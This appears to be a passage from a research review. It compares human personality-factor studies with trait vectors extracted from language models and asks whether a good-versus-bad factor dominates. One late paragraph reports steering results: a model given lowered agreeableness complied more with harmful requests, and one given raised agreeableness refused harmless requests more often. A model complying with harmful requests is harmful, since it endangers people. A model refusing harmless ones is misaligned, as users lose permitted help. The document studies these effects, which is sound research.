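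*Social desirability in personality inventories* (2013) explains the correlations between traits by comparing two equally outgoing people. One answers each item according to what it describes. The other also favours flattering answers, which raises their scores for extraversion and the other four traits. If enough people in a population answer like the second person, five unrelated traits will correlate.

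On this account, items with a flattering answer should contribute most to the general factor. Bäckström and Björklund tested this on three questionnaires, each with 878 to 1,698 respondents. After they reversed the negative items, items with higher average ratings also tended to load more on the first component, with correlations of 0.50, 0.42 and 0.62.

Next came an experiment. Seventy psychology students each rewrote ten items from a standard questionnaire to make them more neutral. The instructions gave the example of changing "Love to help others" to "Have a need to help others". A second group rated the new items for desirability, and 288 of the 607 usable ones were significantly less desirable than the originals. Finally, 127 people answered a selection of the new items along with original ones. Bäckström and Björklund kept the eight most suitable new items for each trait and compared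 the two versions:

| | Original items | Neutral items |
|---|---|---|
| First component | 27.8% | 19.8% |
| First five components together | 71.0% | 61.4% |
| Average correlation between the five scales | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Reliability of the scales | 0.70 to 0.88 | 0.52 to 0.85 |

Less reliable scales would also produce a smaller first component, so the last row is a possible objection. Bäckström and Björklund reply that almost all the loss fell on the first component. The other four together explained 43.2% of the variance in the original version and 41.6% in the neutral one.

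The neutral scales were less independent than their average correlation of 0.09 suggests, because negative correlations partly offset positive ones. Three of the ten were negative, including −0.27 between openness and conscientiousness, and the average ignoring signs was about 0.18. Many of the traits were still related, but their desirable ends no longer went together as consistently. This is roughly what we would expect after removing an evaluative factor from traits that also overlap in other ways.

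A harder objection is that needing to help people is not the same trait as loving to help them. Scores on the old and new versions of each scale correlated between 0.60 and 0.84, and the new agreeableness items did not form a clean factor. Some of the drop may therefore come from changes in what the items describe.

A follow-up experiment by the same two psychologists, *Is the general factor of personality based on evaluative responding?* (2016), makes this less likely to be the full explanation. They again found a robust general factor with standard items and an unreliable one with neutral items. When they rewrote the neutral items to make them evaluative again, the general factor came back. If the first rewrite had merely spoiled the items, a second rewrite probably wouldn't have restored the factor.

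### Good and bad names for the same behaviour

Erik Pettersson, Eric Turkheimer and their colleagues took a different approach and put good and bad versions of the same trait on one list. They drew on the psychologist Dean Peabody's distinction between what a word describes and how favourably it does so. For *The General Factor of Personality and Evaluation*, Pettersson, Turkheimer and colleagues (2012) had 619 people respond to 120 adjectives arranged in 30 sets of four. The set for striving to achieve looked like this:

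| | Unfavourable | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Low striving | Unambitious | Easy-going |
| High striving | Workaholic | Driven |

An ordinary list might contain only "unambitious" and "driven", so a factor that separates them could reflect either ambition or desirability. The balanced list also includes "workaholic", an undesirable word for high ambition, which makes it possible to distinguish the two explanations. A factor for ambition groups "workaholic" with "driven", whereas an evaluative factor groups it with "unambitious", even though those two words describe nearly opposite behaviour. The first six factors from the balanced list still resembled the Big Five.

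In his dissertation, *Evaluation is a Confound in Personality Measurment* (2012), Pettersson isolated evaluation in other sets of items and examined the factors that remained. For signs of disordered personality, these factors had bad traits at both ends. One might run from reckless to rigid, so nobody would label it "badness". For emotions, words for positive feelings clustered with words for anger, presumably because both involve moving towards something. An ordinary analysis would have put them at opposite ends of its first component.

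Pettersson argues that the non-evaluative factors are also more useful, and reports that they related more sensibly to people's everyday behaviour and interests. He had also expected that isolating evaluation would reveal stronger links between traits and specific genes, but the traits accounted for less than 1% of the variance whether or not evaluation was isolated.

Studies that compare people's self-ratings with ratings by others provide some independent support. Saucier and colleagues (2001), in *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex*, found that people and their peers agreed more on scales free of evaluation than on ordinary ones. Two people can more easily agree that someone is cautious than agree on whether the caution is good, so some of the evaluation in a rating seems to come from the rater.

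### The case for a real general factor

In *Is there a Meaningful General Factor of Personality?*, van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu (2021) propose instead that the general factor reflects social effectiveness, or emotional intelligence. Someone who understands other people, and wants to act on that understanding, will come across as friendlier, calmer, more reliable and more flexible than someone with the same temperament who doesn't. The correlations between desirable traits would then be real rather than a measurement error.

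They estimate that the factor usually accounts for 20% to 60% of the variance, depending on the questionnaire and the sample. They do not think it makes narrower traits redundant, since people can be friendly and lazy, or sociable and anxious.

Van der Linden and colleagues' best evidence comes from outcomes measured outside the questionnaires. People who score high on the general factor tend to do better at work, commit fewer offences and become leaders more often. In a meta-analysis they cite, extraversion correlated at 0.15 with job performance, but at −0.01 after the analysts removed the general factor. Extraversion therefore seems to predict job performance only through what it shares with the other traits. If supervisors supply the performance ratings, they might simply give higher ratings to people they like. That explanation works less well for the objective performance measures and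 delinquency records that Van der Linden and colleagues also cite.

They also raise a good objection to neutral wording. If some people really do behave in more desirable ways, then removing desirable content from the items removes part of what the items ought to measure. The general factor would therefore shrink whether it came from bias or substance. They add that neutral wording shrinks the factor but never eliminates it, which is hard to reconcile with the 2016 experiment, where the factor became unreliable. The rewording experiments mainly show that evaluative content causes much of the factor's size, but they cannot show why people respond to that content as they do.

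The two sides also disagree about whether different raters agree on a person's general factor. Critics say that self-ratings and other people's ratings barely agree on it. Van der Linden and colleagues answer that these critics first adjusted for agreement on the Big Five, which removed the overlap they were looking for. They report that direct comparisons find substantial agreement. The greater agreement on non-evaluative scales fits either view, because ratings could mix a real general trait with a good deal of personal bias.

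Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and their colleagues hold a third view, that there is no higher factor above the broad traits to explain. They attribute the correlations between broad traits to overlaps among the narrower traits beneath them, as with the three vices, where each pair shares an ingredient but none is common to all three. Van der Linden and colleagues object that this removes the correlations without explaining them, but the overlaps can be real even if nobody knows their cause.

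### Lists made only of dark traits

Some psychologists deliberately study only bad traits. Morten Moshagen, Ingo Zettler and Benjamin Hilbig argue that narcissism, psychopathy, sadism, spitefulness and similar traits stem from one disposition, which they call the dark factor of personality, or D. Someone high in D pursues personal gain while ignoring, accepting or enjoying the harm this causes others, and holds beliefs that justify doing so.

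*Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (2019) looked for a short list of questions that measures D. It began with questionnaires for 12 dark traits, with 184 items in all, and used answers from more than 165,000 people to produce lists of 70, 35 and 16 items. A single factor described each list well.

Moshagen and colleagues hold that the exact choice of items matters little, as long as there are enough of them and they are varied. They cite analyses in which random subsets of the items gave almost the same factor. But every subset came from a pool of dark traits, so the analyses show that D doesn't depend on a few particular dark items but don't measure how large it would be on a list that also covered humour, curiosity or formality.

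Balancing the direction of a questionnaire's items does not widen the range of traits it covers. Only 10 of the 93 items in Moshagen and colleagues' earlier work were reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counted against the dark trait, so people who tend to agree with any statement would have scored high on D. For the new pool, the researchers rewrote about a third of the items to balance the two directions. This deals with the tendency to agree, but the range of traits stayed as narrow as before, because an item that denies being spiteful is still about spite.

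None of this refutes D, because its proponents define it as what dark traits have in common and do not claim that it is the main dimension of personality. They even left out one trait from their earlier list, self-interest, because pursuing success and happiness rarely harms anyone. They also have evidence from beyond the list, since people with high D scores behaved more selfishly in tasks with real money at stake, and in other work D predicted people's dark traits four years later. A study of a model's vices could likewise make a modest claim about what the vices share and test it on behaviour that was not used to derive the vectors.

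Researchers who study personality disorders agree less about what the common factor in their data is. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reanalysed one of the main questionnaires in *The Evaluative Factor in Self-Ratings of Personality Disorder*, a post on his blog Replication Index. Its 25 scales measure problems such as deceitfulness and impulsivity, and almost nobody would want a high score on any of them. All 25 loaded on one general factor, 23 of them above 0.5, and only five loaded more strongly on one of the Big Five. The general factor also correlated at 0.84 with the common factor of a second questionnaire, which measures how severely someone's personality is impaired.

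Clinical researchers usually interpret such a factor as the overall severity of a person's problems. Schimmack thinks it more likely reflects a habit of giving flattering or unflattering answers. A similar factor appears when people rate their ordinary personality traits, and he cites studies in which it did not match acquaintances' ratings. Gillian McCabe, Joshua Oltmanns and Thomas Widiger had also found this overlap, but they think it more likely that people describe themselves fairly honestly and that some really have many undesirable traits. They concede that their results do not rule out evaluative bias.

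Schimmack's weakest argument is that the distribution of high scores fits a response style better than a real disposition. He points out that 44% of respondents were not in the top tenth on any of the 25 scales, while only 5% were in the top tenth on more than ten. If the scales were unrelated, only about 7% of people would be in the top tenth on none of them, so the scales are clearly related. But a real disposition that a minority of people have would produce the same lopsided pattern.

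His argument from acquaintances is better because it uses information from outside the list. When every scale measures something bad and every answer is a self-report, severity and unflattering self-description predict nearly the same correlations, so more scales of the same kind would not help tell the two apart.

### From people to trait vectors

The factors in most of these studies describe how people differ. Kindness and honesty correlate if kind people also tend to be honest, or if raters attribute both traits to people they like. If every cruel person in a town happened to be formal as well, ratings of the townspeople would link cruelty with formality, even though no one thinks the two belong together. A trait-vector factor comes from similarity between directions inside a single model, so cruelty and dishonesty can have similar vectors without any variation between individuals.

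Petrova and Burden's alignment factor is therefore the most similar to the general factor of personality, since it came from scores that differed across 24 models. Trait vectors are closer to the sorting study by Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan, which measured how people think traits go together. Evidence that socially skilled people do better at work, or that people flatter themselves in questionnaires, doesn't bear directly on that kind of structure.

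Response bias cannot arise in the same way, because nobody asks the model to rate itself when extracting a trait vector. A related error can still occur when the judge model filters the responses. If it scores harsh answers highly for every vice, the examples of dishonesty that pass the filter will also be harsh, and the vectors for different vices will be more alike than they should be.

But evaluative meaning can carry over to language models. Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, found that models' associations among 435 trait adjectives yield a first factor much like the one in people's ratings, even though no respondents were trying to look good. Neutral wording had two effects on Bäckström and Björklund's volunteers: it made the items' meaning less favourable and reduced the temptation to give a flattering answer. Only the first effect applies to a model, so we can't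 use the drop from 27.8% to 19.8% to estimate how much a neutral description of a trait would change its vector.

Human bias could also reach the model through its training text. People who dislike someone tend to describe that person as bad in several ways, and novelists often give one villain many vices. A model trained on such writing could represent cruelty, greed and dishonesty as similar because writers attribute them to the same people.

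## What different trait lists have found in language models

Several teams have each extracted vectors for more than a hundred traits, drawing their lists from personality inventories, a public quiz about fictional characters and the suggestions of another language model. Others have used short lists such as the Big Five. Zeng and colleagues describe most earlier lists as small and narrow, and few of these studies were designed to test how the list affects the result. Comparing them still gives some idea of what happens to the good-versus-bad factor when a list contains more than vices.

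### Careful traits against careless ones

Lu and colleagues drew up their 240 traits by going back and forth with Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's models. They extracted the vectors from three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The named trait was always the positive pole and the opposing behaviour the negative one, whether the trait was a virtue like "generous" or a fault like "petty", so the keying is mixed. These are the five traits at each end of the first component:

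| Model | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Methodical, calm, conscientious, moderate, structuralist | Edgy, whimsical, mercurial, zealous, goofy |
| Qwen 3 32B | Calm, solemn, serious, methodical, conscientious | Mercurial, edgy, temperamental, irreverent, manic |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Diplomatic, supportive, conscientious, strategic, earnest | Flippant, impulsive, visceral, petty, bitter |

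This component only partly separates good traits from bad ones. Most people would rather be called conscientious than petty, but being whimsical or goofy isn't a moral failing, and being solemn isn't much of a virtue. In Gemma and Qwen the component looks more like restraint against lack of restraint, while in Llama it has more to do with how someone treats other people. The loadings are still similar across the three models, correlating at more than 0.81 between any two and at 0.93 between Gemma and Qwen.

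Lu and colleagues plot the first component's share of the variance without stating the number, but a minimum can be worked out from their other results. In Gemma and Qwen, it takes four components to reach 70% of the variance, so the first, which is the largest, must account for at least 17.5%. In Llama it takes seven, so the first must account for at least 10%.

Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky (2024) found something similar in an older study, *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*, which used a different list. They collected 179 traits from the Big Five, a six-factor alternative called HEXACO, and everyday adjectives. They used an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B so that the model would act out even very undesirable traits. They subtracted the activations for a neutral prompt from the activations for each trait, rather than subtracting those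 for the opposite trait. They then standardised the vectors, which normally includes centring.

Allbert and colleagues' first component has "neglectful", "uninterested" and "apathetic" at one end and "strategic thinker", "visionary pragmatist" and "planner" at the other. The loadings are strong, at about 0.73 for "neglectful" and −0.69 for "strategic thinker", but they do not report how much of the variance the component explains. Their trait list may have strengthened this component, because it includes near-duplicates such as "innovative" and "innovative thinker", or "practical" and "practical thinker", and each extra copy adds weight to whatever direction the copies share.

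Geng and colleagues took their list from the Statistical "Which Character" Personality Quiz, a website where volunteers have given more than 77 million ratings of fictional characters. Each of its roughly 500 scales has two named poles. They removed scales about looks, demographics and occupations, and scales on which too few characters scored near either pole. After extraction, 385 scales remained.

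The first component explained 37% of the variance. Its high-loading scales include knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy, deep–shallow, vague–precise and factual–exaggerating, and Geng and colleagues interpret it as intellectual competence. It is fairly similar to the components from the other two studies, since a methodical planner would score well on all three and a flippant, careless person would score badly.

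Centring hardly matters for this list. Geng and colleagues subtracted the first pole of each pair from the second, in the order the quiz printed them. The better pole comes first in some pairs, such as warm–cold, and second in others, such as cruel–kind. The good and bad directions therefore largely cancel, leaving an average vector only 6.8% as long as a typical one. Subtracting this average removes less than half a percent of the total variation, but for the eight vices discussed earlier, centring removed the entire evaluative factor.

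### Where kindness and cruelty end up

Geng and colleagues found that kindness and cruelty load mainly on the second component, which explains 22% of the variance. Its high-loading scales include warm–cold, forgiving–vengeful and cruel–kind, but also joyful–miserable and sunny–gloomy, so it combines treating people well with being cheerful. The two components match the intellectual and social axes that Rosenberg and colleagues found in 1968 when people sorted trait words.

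Both components have a good end, so they can be combined into a single good-versus-bad direction. A line halfway between "competent" and "warm" would account for the average of the two shares, 29.5%, which is more than warmth accounts for alone. The results count against the narrower claim that kindness and competence have much the same direction in the model. If their vectors had been similar, the first component would have combined them, and the second would have contrasted kind but incompetent people with competent but cold ones.

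Geng and colleagues asked for scenarios in which neither response would be more ethical or imply greater competence, which makes it more notable that both components still have a good end. In the wallet question from the original persona vector work, by contrast, keeping the cash is plainly wrong. Geng and colleagues only partly succeeded, since a later check flagged 54 of the 402 scales (about 13%) as having one ethically worse pole. That is still a far smaller share than in a study of safety failures.

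The warmth scales may partly reflect how people talk. Geng and colleagues compared the trait vectors with the activations for lines quoted from 256 characters not used to extract the vectors. Across all 385 traits, the median correlation with human ratings of the characters was 0.33. Little John's blunt lines scored as cold and self-interested, although people rate him as a warm companion. This error would be less likely if the vectors captured only conduct towards others, though a few quotations may also give too little evidence of what a character does.

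Allbert and colleagues' results divide the vices even further. Their second component has "amiable", "outgoing" and "sociable" at one end and "unsympathetic", "loner" and "aloof" at the other. The worst traits on the list, such as "violent", "murderous" and "sadistic", are most prominent on the fifth component, where the opposite traits include "arrogant", "showy", "conventional" and "confident" rather than virtues. Some of these vices also load on the third component, where "sadistic", "greedy" and "corrupt" are opposite "timid", "shy" and "modest".

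This is roughly what the earlier algebra predicts. Clustering the 179 traits put 14 of the most extreme vices in one group. These vices are similar enough to form their own component, but they make up only 8% of the list, which is too few to dominate it.

Lu and colleagues' third component partly separates kind traits from unkind ones in Gemma and Qwen. In both models, "empathetic" and "accommodating" are at one end. The other end includes "arrogant" and "dominant" in Gemma, and "cynical" and "callous" in Qwen. But "gregarious" is also at the first end and "esoteric" at the second, so Lu and colleagues describe the component mainly as accessible versus erudite. In Llama, supportive and petty traits already appear on the first component. The trait list was the same for all three models, so the list alone can't explain which component warmth appears on.

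### Goodness or resemblance to the Assistant

Lu and colleagues interpret their first component as resemblance to the Assistant, the helpful character that developers train a chatbot to play by default. Traits would then be ordered by how typical they are of the Assistant, with conscientiousness and calm at the most typical end and whimsy at the other.

Lu and colleagues draw their main evidence from a second list, of 275 roles such as editor, gamer, oracle and ghost, which they also drew up with Claude Sonnet 4. A role has no obvious opposite, so they computed each role vector by averaging the model's activations while it played that role. Some roles yielded two vectors, one for responses fully in character and one for responses in which the model still identified itself as an AI. This gave between 377 and 463 vectors for each model. They centred these vectors before computing components.

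The first component runs from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards, ghosts and leviathans, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. Its loadings correlate at more than 0.92 between any two of the three models. The model's default activations lie 3% of the way in from the consultant end of the range. On each of the next nine components, they lie between 27% and 50% of the way in from the edge.

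The first component puts bards opposite reviewers, which a good-versus-bad factor would not do. Such a factor could have appeared, since the list of roles includes narcissists, saboteurs and smugglers, but none of these is among the five most extreme roles on the first component in any of the models. The closest thing to a moral axis is Qwen's third component, which has caregivers, counsellors and healers at one end and hackers, spies, saboteurs and smugglers at the other. Lu and colleagues tentatively label it empathetic versus blunt.

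Individual traits also support their interpretation. The traits least similar to Gemma's default activations include "petty" and "disorganized", but also "poetic" and "romantic". Qwen's include "goofy", and its least similar roles include poets and comedians. A poet is very different from a customer service chatbot without being a bad person. If the component tracked only goodness, these harmless traits and roles should have been nearer the middle.

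The two explanations overlap a good deal because developers want the Assistant to be good, and so train it to have virtues such as patience and generosity. Claude also helped draw up the lists, and a model trained to be an Assistant might tend to suggest traits and roles obviously unlike its own. That would make resemblance to the Assistant a larger part of the variation. Lu and colleagues did not compare their lists with ones written by people, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

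They also ran the role analysis on the base version of Gemma, which has not had the training that produces the Assistant. Its first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the finished model, and they conclude that the axes probably come from the original training text. However, the base model was processing responses that the finished model had written, so the match shows that both versions represent the same text in nearly the same way. It is weaker evidence that the base model would vary its own characters along these axes.

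### Short lists designed to be independent

A Big Five list contains one trait for each of five broad factors, which psychologists chose because they vary fairly independently in people. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, tested whether such lists also give independent trait vectors in language models. It compared the Big Five, the Myers–Briggs scheme (MBTI) and an ad hoc collection of traits in three model families. The vectors for the Big Five and MBTI had an effective rank of 97–99%, compared with 85% for the ad hoc collection. The paper concludes that independence depends mainly on how the list is designed and less on the model.

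Effective rank measures how many directions a set of vectors really fills. The usual formula is

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the proportion belonging to component $i$. Dividing by the number of vectors gives a percentage. Five vectors at right angles have an effective rank of 5, or 100%, while five identical vectors have an effective rank of 1, or 20%.

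Researchers commonly compute the proportions from either $\sigma_i$, the square root of the sum of squared entries along each component, or $\sigma_i^2$, which the variance shares also use. The workshop abstract gives the percentages without specifying which version they use, and the choice makes a large difference. For the eight vices in the earlier example, whose first component was almost four times as large as the second, the effective rank is 97% with $\sigma_i$ and 85% with $\sigma_i^2$.

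A score of 97% could therefore mean that the traits are almost unrelated or that they share a clear common factor. For five traits with equal cosines between every pair, an effective rank of 98% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.1 if it is computed from $\sigma_i^2$ and about 0.23 if it is computed from $\sigma_i$. At a cosine of 0.23, the first component would hold 38% of the variance, nearly twice the 20% it would hold if the traits were unrelated.

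The abstract doesn't mention keying or centring either. Keying makes no difference to effective rank if the vectors are uncentred, as they probably were here. Centring five vectors would leave at most four dimensions, so a list with one vector for each Big Five trait could not score above 80%.

The length of a trait list also matters. By a related measure, the effective number of directions introduced earlier, Geng and colleagues' 385 traits fill only 5.16 directions, little more than 1% of the maximum. Any list that long will contain many traits with similar meanings. An ad hoc list can easily score lower than the Big Five because its traits overlap in the same way, so the gap between 85% and 97% need not come from evaluation. The gap still supports the broader point that a researcher can make the same model's vectors look more or less related by choosing different traits.

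Other work on the Big Five finds that the traits overlap considerably. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* concludes that they share a low-rank subspace, a small set of directions common to all of them. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) looked at the effect on behaviour. They steered Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B up and down along each trait vector, asked the models questions from a personality interview, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers for all five traits from 1 to 5.

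Steering often changed another trait about as much as the intended one. In Llama, steering openness up rather than down raised the openness score by 3.1 points and lowered the neuroticism score by 3.5. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that steering moves the model along a "broader social axis" rather than a single trait.

Their results fit a good-versus-bad factor well. They report the largest side effect for each of the five traits, in two models, with three versions of the vectors. In all 30 cases, more of one desirable trait came with more of another or with less neuroticism, while more neuroticism came with less agreeableness or extraversion. If the side effects had nothing to do with desirability, at least a few should have gone the other way.

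The judge model may have contributed to this by giving pleasant, confident answers high marks for openness, agreeableness and emotional stability together, much as people do when they rate someone they like. Some of the pattern also depends on the model being steered, since steering Ministral with the original vector changed its neuroticism score by only 0.7 points.

Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove the overlap in two of their three versions of the vectors. In the strictest version, they adjusted the five vectors until every pair was at right angles. The side effects remained. Steering Llama for openness still lowered neuroticism by 3.0 points. The answers also became less fluent. The workshop paper likewise found that a procedure of this kind removed the geometric overlap but had a negligible effect on behaviour.

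Geometry may explain part of this. The five vectors at right angles span the same five dimensions as the originals, and those dimensions include any direction the originals shared. The squared loadings of the new vectors on that direction must add up to 1, so if the five traits share it equally, each has a loading of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. Before the adjustment, with cosines of 0.25 between the vectors, the loading was about 0.63. The adjustment therefore weakens the shared direction in each vector but cannot remove it. Removing it would require subtracting it from every vector, and the five results could then no longer all be at right angles to one another.

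The results also depend on how the directions are extracted. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) used regression to find the direction that best predicts each Big Five score from the activations, and these directions interfered little with one another. Regression tends to give less weight to activations that also respond to other traits, because they make the predictions worse, while subtracting one average from another makes no such adjustment. The study also computed the directions in which the same activations varied most, without using the scores. At the last token, these were almost at right angles to the trait directions, so the largest component in a set of activations may have little to do with the traits under study.

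### Factors from ordinary conversations

In all of these studies, researchers chose the traits and had the model act them out or matched its activations to trait scores. *Persona Cartography* (2026) instead describes a way to look for factors without naming traits in advance. The team ran 2,500 15-turn conversations between Llama 3.1 8B and a simulated user, who had one of 25 personality types and followed one of 100 scripts. At the end of each conversation, the team asked the model 72 two-choice questions. They then ran a factor analysis on the answers.

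The team found four factors, which they named tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. Initiative explained the most variance. Answers to the questions for each factor were fairly consistent, with reliabilities between 0.72 and 0.87, and the factors partly reappeared in other models. None of the four names suggests a general good-versus-bad factor, although people may well prefer one end of some factors, such as a friendlier tone.

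That absence isn't strong evidence against such a factor, because a chatbot is seldom cruel or dishonest in everyday conversation, so its good conduct varies too little to form a factor. A list of vices has the same limitation, except that goodness is roughly constant at the low end of the scale instead of the high end. The analysis also used a rotation that allows the factors to correlate, and as with the Big Five, rotation can spread a general evaluative factor over several narrower ones.

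The questionnaire still influences which factors can appear. A factor for initiative can appear only if several of the 72 questions are about something like initiative. The factors describe how one model's answers vary between conversations, so they are more like the factors from human personality questionnaires than like components of trait vectors.

In another part of the same project, the team trained small add-ons that raise or lower each Big Five trait in a model. Lowering agreeableness made Llama more willing to comply with harmful requests. Raising it made the model harder to trick into harmful answers, but also made it refuse harmless requests more often. The more desirable pole of the trait didn't improve conduct in every respect, which is a reason to be careful about calling a trait good.

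The team also trained a control add-on meant to leave all five traits unchanged. It had almost as large an effect as the high-agreeableness add-on on how often the model wrongly apologised when a user pushed back. The training procedure evidently had its own effect, which all the add-ons might share, much as extraction can add a common element to every trait vector.

### How much the list explains

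Evaluative content remains even with broader trait lists. In all three large trait studies, the first component has an end that most people would prefer. The traits at that end mostly describe being careful, composed or competent, and kindness is usually secondary. The clearest exception is Llama 3.3 70B, whose first component includes both kindness and these other traits. These results give little support to the claim that a specifically moral axis dominates. They give more support to the idea that models represent several kinds of desirable character, mixed with style and resemblance to the Assistant.

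It is hard to know how much of the variation between studies comes from the trait lists. Geng and colleagues used a different model from Lu and colleagues, prompted it with the names of fictional characters, and wrote scenarios designed not to favour either pole. Any of these choices could have helped separate competence from warmth.

The best evidence that the list matters comes from comparisons within a study. Lu and colleagues used the same three models for traits and roles, and the end opposite the Assistant changed from flippant and impulsive traits to roles like ghost and bard. The method also differed slightly, because the role vectors had no opposite pole to subtract. The workshop paper changed the list within three model families and found a difference in each comparison, although its lists may also have differed in length.

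Geng and colleagues found that the prompt affects the results even when the trait list and model stay the same. For 220 traits, they compared the similarities between the model's vectors with the similarities in people's ratings of characters. The correlation was 0.64 when the prompt named only the trait, 0.71 when it named only a character and 0.78 when it named both. Most of the agreement therefore remains without characters, but including them increases it. Each of the 385 traits had up to ten example characters, drawn from only 877 in total, so many characters must have appeared under several traits. Two traits' vectors could become more alike simply because the same villain was an example of both.

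The wording of the prompt can also change which traits stay on the list. When the prompt named only the trait, 255 of 402 scales gave enough usable responses. Of the 54 scales with an ethically worse pole, 18 dropped out because the model did not act out that pole often enough. None of the 54 failed for this reason when the prompt also named a character. A balanced list could therefore lose many of its moral traits because of how the prompts were written.

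*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, found that the same trait, such as assertiveness, gave different vectors when the model played different personas. If one study extracts vectors from the default Assistant and another from fictional characters, their vectors for the same trait may not be directly comparable.

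The table lists the main choices and results. The minimum shares for Lu and colleagues follow from the number of components needed to explain 70% of the variance.

| Study | List | Models | Keying and centring | Leading factor | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allbert and colleagues | 179 traits from inventories and adjectives | Llama 3 8B, uncensored | Trait minus neutral; standardised | Strategic against neglectful | Not stated |
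| Lu and colleagues, traits | 240 traits drawn up with Claude | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Named trait minus opposite; centred | Conscientious against impulsive | At least 17.5%, 17.5% and 10% |
| Lu and colleagues, roles | 275 roles drawn up with Claude | Same three | No opposite pole; centred | Assistant-like against fantastical | At least 17.5%, 9% and 4% |
| Geng and colleagues | 385 two-pole scales from a public quiz | Qwen 2.5 7B | Second pole minus first; centring has little effect | Competence, then warmth | 37%, then 22% |
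| *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* | Big Five, MBTI and an ad hoc list | Three model families | Not stated | None named | Not stated; effective rank 97–99% for Big Five and MBTI, 85% for ad hoc |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Big Five | Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B | High minus low; centring not stated | A "broader social axis" in behaviour | Not stated |
| *Persona Cartography* | 72 questions after ordinary conversations | Llama 3.1 8B | Not stated; no trait vectors | Initiative | Not stated |

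## Drawing up the list and adding value-neutral traits

A researcher should decide which set of traits the claim is about before choosing any words. A list of faults could support the claim that one direction dominates the faults developers train against, but not the claim that one direction dominates all the ways replies can differ.

Better sampling can't fully solve the problem for the broader claim, because nobody has a complete list of the ways replies can differ. Adding unrelated neutral traits also lowers every factor's share of the variance, so a researcher could make the good-versus-bad factor look almost as small as they liked. Researchers can still use a designed list to test the narrower claim that this factor remains the largest when other factors have had a fair chance to form.

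### Where to find the traits

Researchers have five main places to look, and each one tilts the list in its own way:

| Source | Favours | Tends to omit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns | Faults that developers want to prevent | Harmless differences in manner |
| Dictionary sample | Words for praising and blaming people | Neutral traits, and chatbot habits that have no everyday adjective |
| Psychological inventory | Broad traits, usually with one flattering pole | Extreme vices, and behaviour specific to AI |
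| Words suggested by a language model | Vivid contrasts, perhaps with the model's own manner | Differences the model rarely writes about |
| Observed behaviour | Common differences between ordinary replies | Rare conduct, including most serious wrongdoing |

Even a list drawn from a dictionary, which may seem the fairest source, can contain few neutral words. In *An English list of trait words*, Britz, Rader and colleagues (2022) had 822 Americans rate 500 trait adjectives. The average ratings clustered around two peaks, one moderately good and one moderately bad, with few neutral words between them. A random sample of such words would give a researcher mostly virtues and vices.

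Organising a trait list by domain lets readers see which population a result covers and check whether it holds in every domain. The 53-trait inventory that Zeng and colleagues published in July 2026 is organised this way, with 17 traits for a clinician talking to a patient, 19 general ones, eight for teaching young children and nine for an AI agent carrying out tasks. It describes the high and low ends of each trait.

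All eight teaching traits in the inventory are virtues, such as "patient" and "authentic/dependable", despite its rule of mixing desirable and undesirable traits in each domain. A few of the general traits are nearly neutral, such as "humorous" and "loquacious", but the list doesn't include formality, technicality or concreteness.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) covers a wider range of traits. Its 50 behaviours include capital letters, double spacing, the Big Five, deception and impersonations of Marie Curie. This variety can reveal factors other than value. But if every neutral trait is a formatting habit and every bad trait is a broad disposition, a component that separates the two groups may reflect breadth more than value. Neutral traits should therefore be about as broad as the virtues and vices in the list.

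### Rating every trait before extraction

Raters should judge the traits before anyone extracts the vectors, because a researcher who has already seen the components may label an ambiguous trait in whichever way fits those components.

Raters should see the descriptions that will go into the prompts as well as the trait names. *PERSONA* calls the low end of conscientiousness "careless" but describes it as spontaneous, flexible and comfortable with improvisation. Most people would probably rate the name as a fault and the description as close to neutral.

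The instructions have to explain what "good" means. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, separated two of the possible meanings. They gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 language models and had three psychology students rate 300 of the items on seven-point scales. The two relevant scales work like this:

- **Pleasantness**, which the study calls valence, is how pleasant or unpleasant the thing described would be to have. Raters had to ignore whether agreeing with the item was socially desirable or morally correct.
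- **Social desirability** is how favourably agreeing with the item would portray someone under ordinary social norms. Raters had to set aside their own approval.

A private struggle, for example, is unpleasant to live through, but admitting to it may win sympathy.

Ratings of pleasantness and desirability both correlated with how items related to the main component of the models' answers, at −0.32 and −0.39 respectively. When Plisiecki and colleagues put all six of their rated properties into one regression, desirability still had a clear association and pleasantness did not.

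Moral worth needs a third scale, which their study did not include. Raters could judge how right or wrong it is to behave in a certain way, with a separate option for "not a moral matter". Without that option, raters would give the midpoint both to traits that have nothing to do with morality and to traits that are partly right and partly wrong.

Ratings of social desirability can't replace this scale, because they can give nearly the same score to a trait that wrongs other people and one that doesn't. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had two language models rate personality statements from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable). "Cut others to pieces", which describes wronging other people, averaged 1.00, and "Dislike myself", which doesn't, averaged 1.02.

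For most trait words, different kinds of rating will be nearly the same. Britz and colleagues asked some people how positive each word was for them personally and others how desirable society considers it. The two sets of averages correlated at 0.99. Only eight of the 500 words were positive on one scale and negative on the other, including "eccentric" (0.31 personally and −0.30 socially, on a scale from −3 to 3). Distinguishing a moral factor from a pleasantness factor therefore requires deliberately including traits on which the ratings differ.

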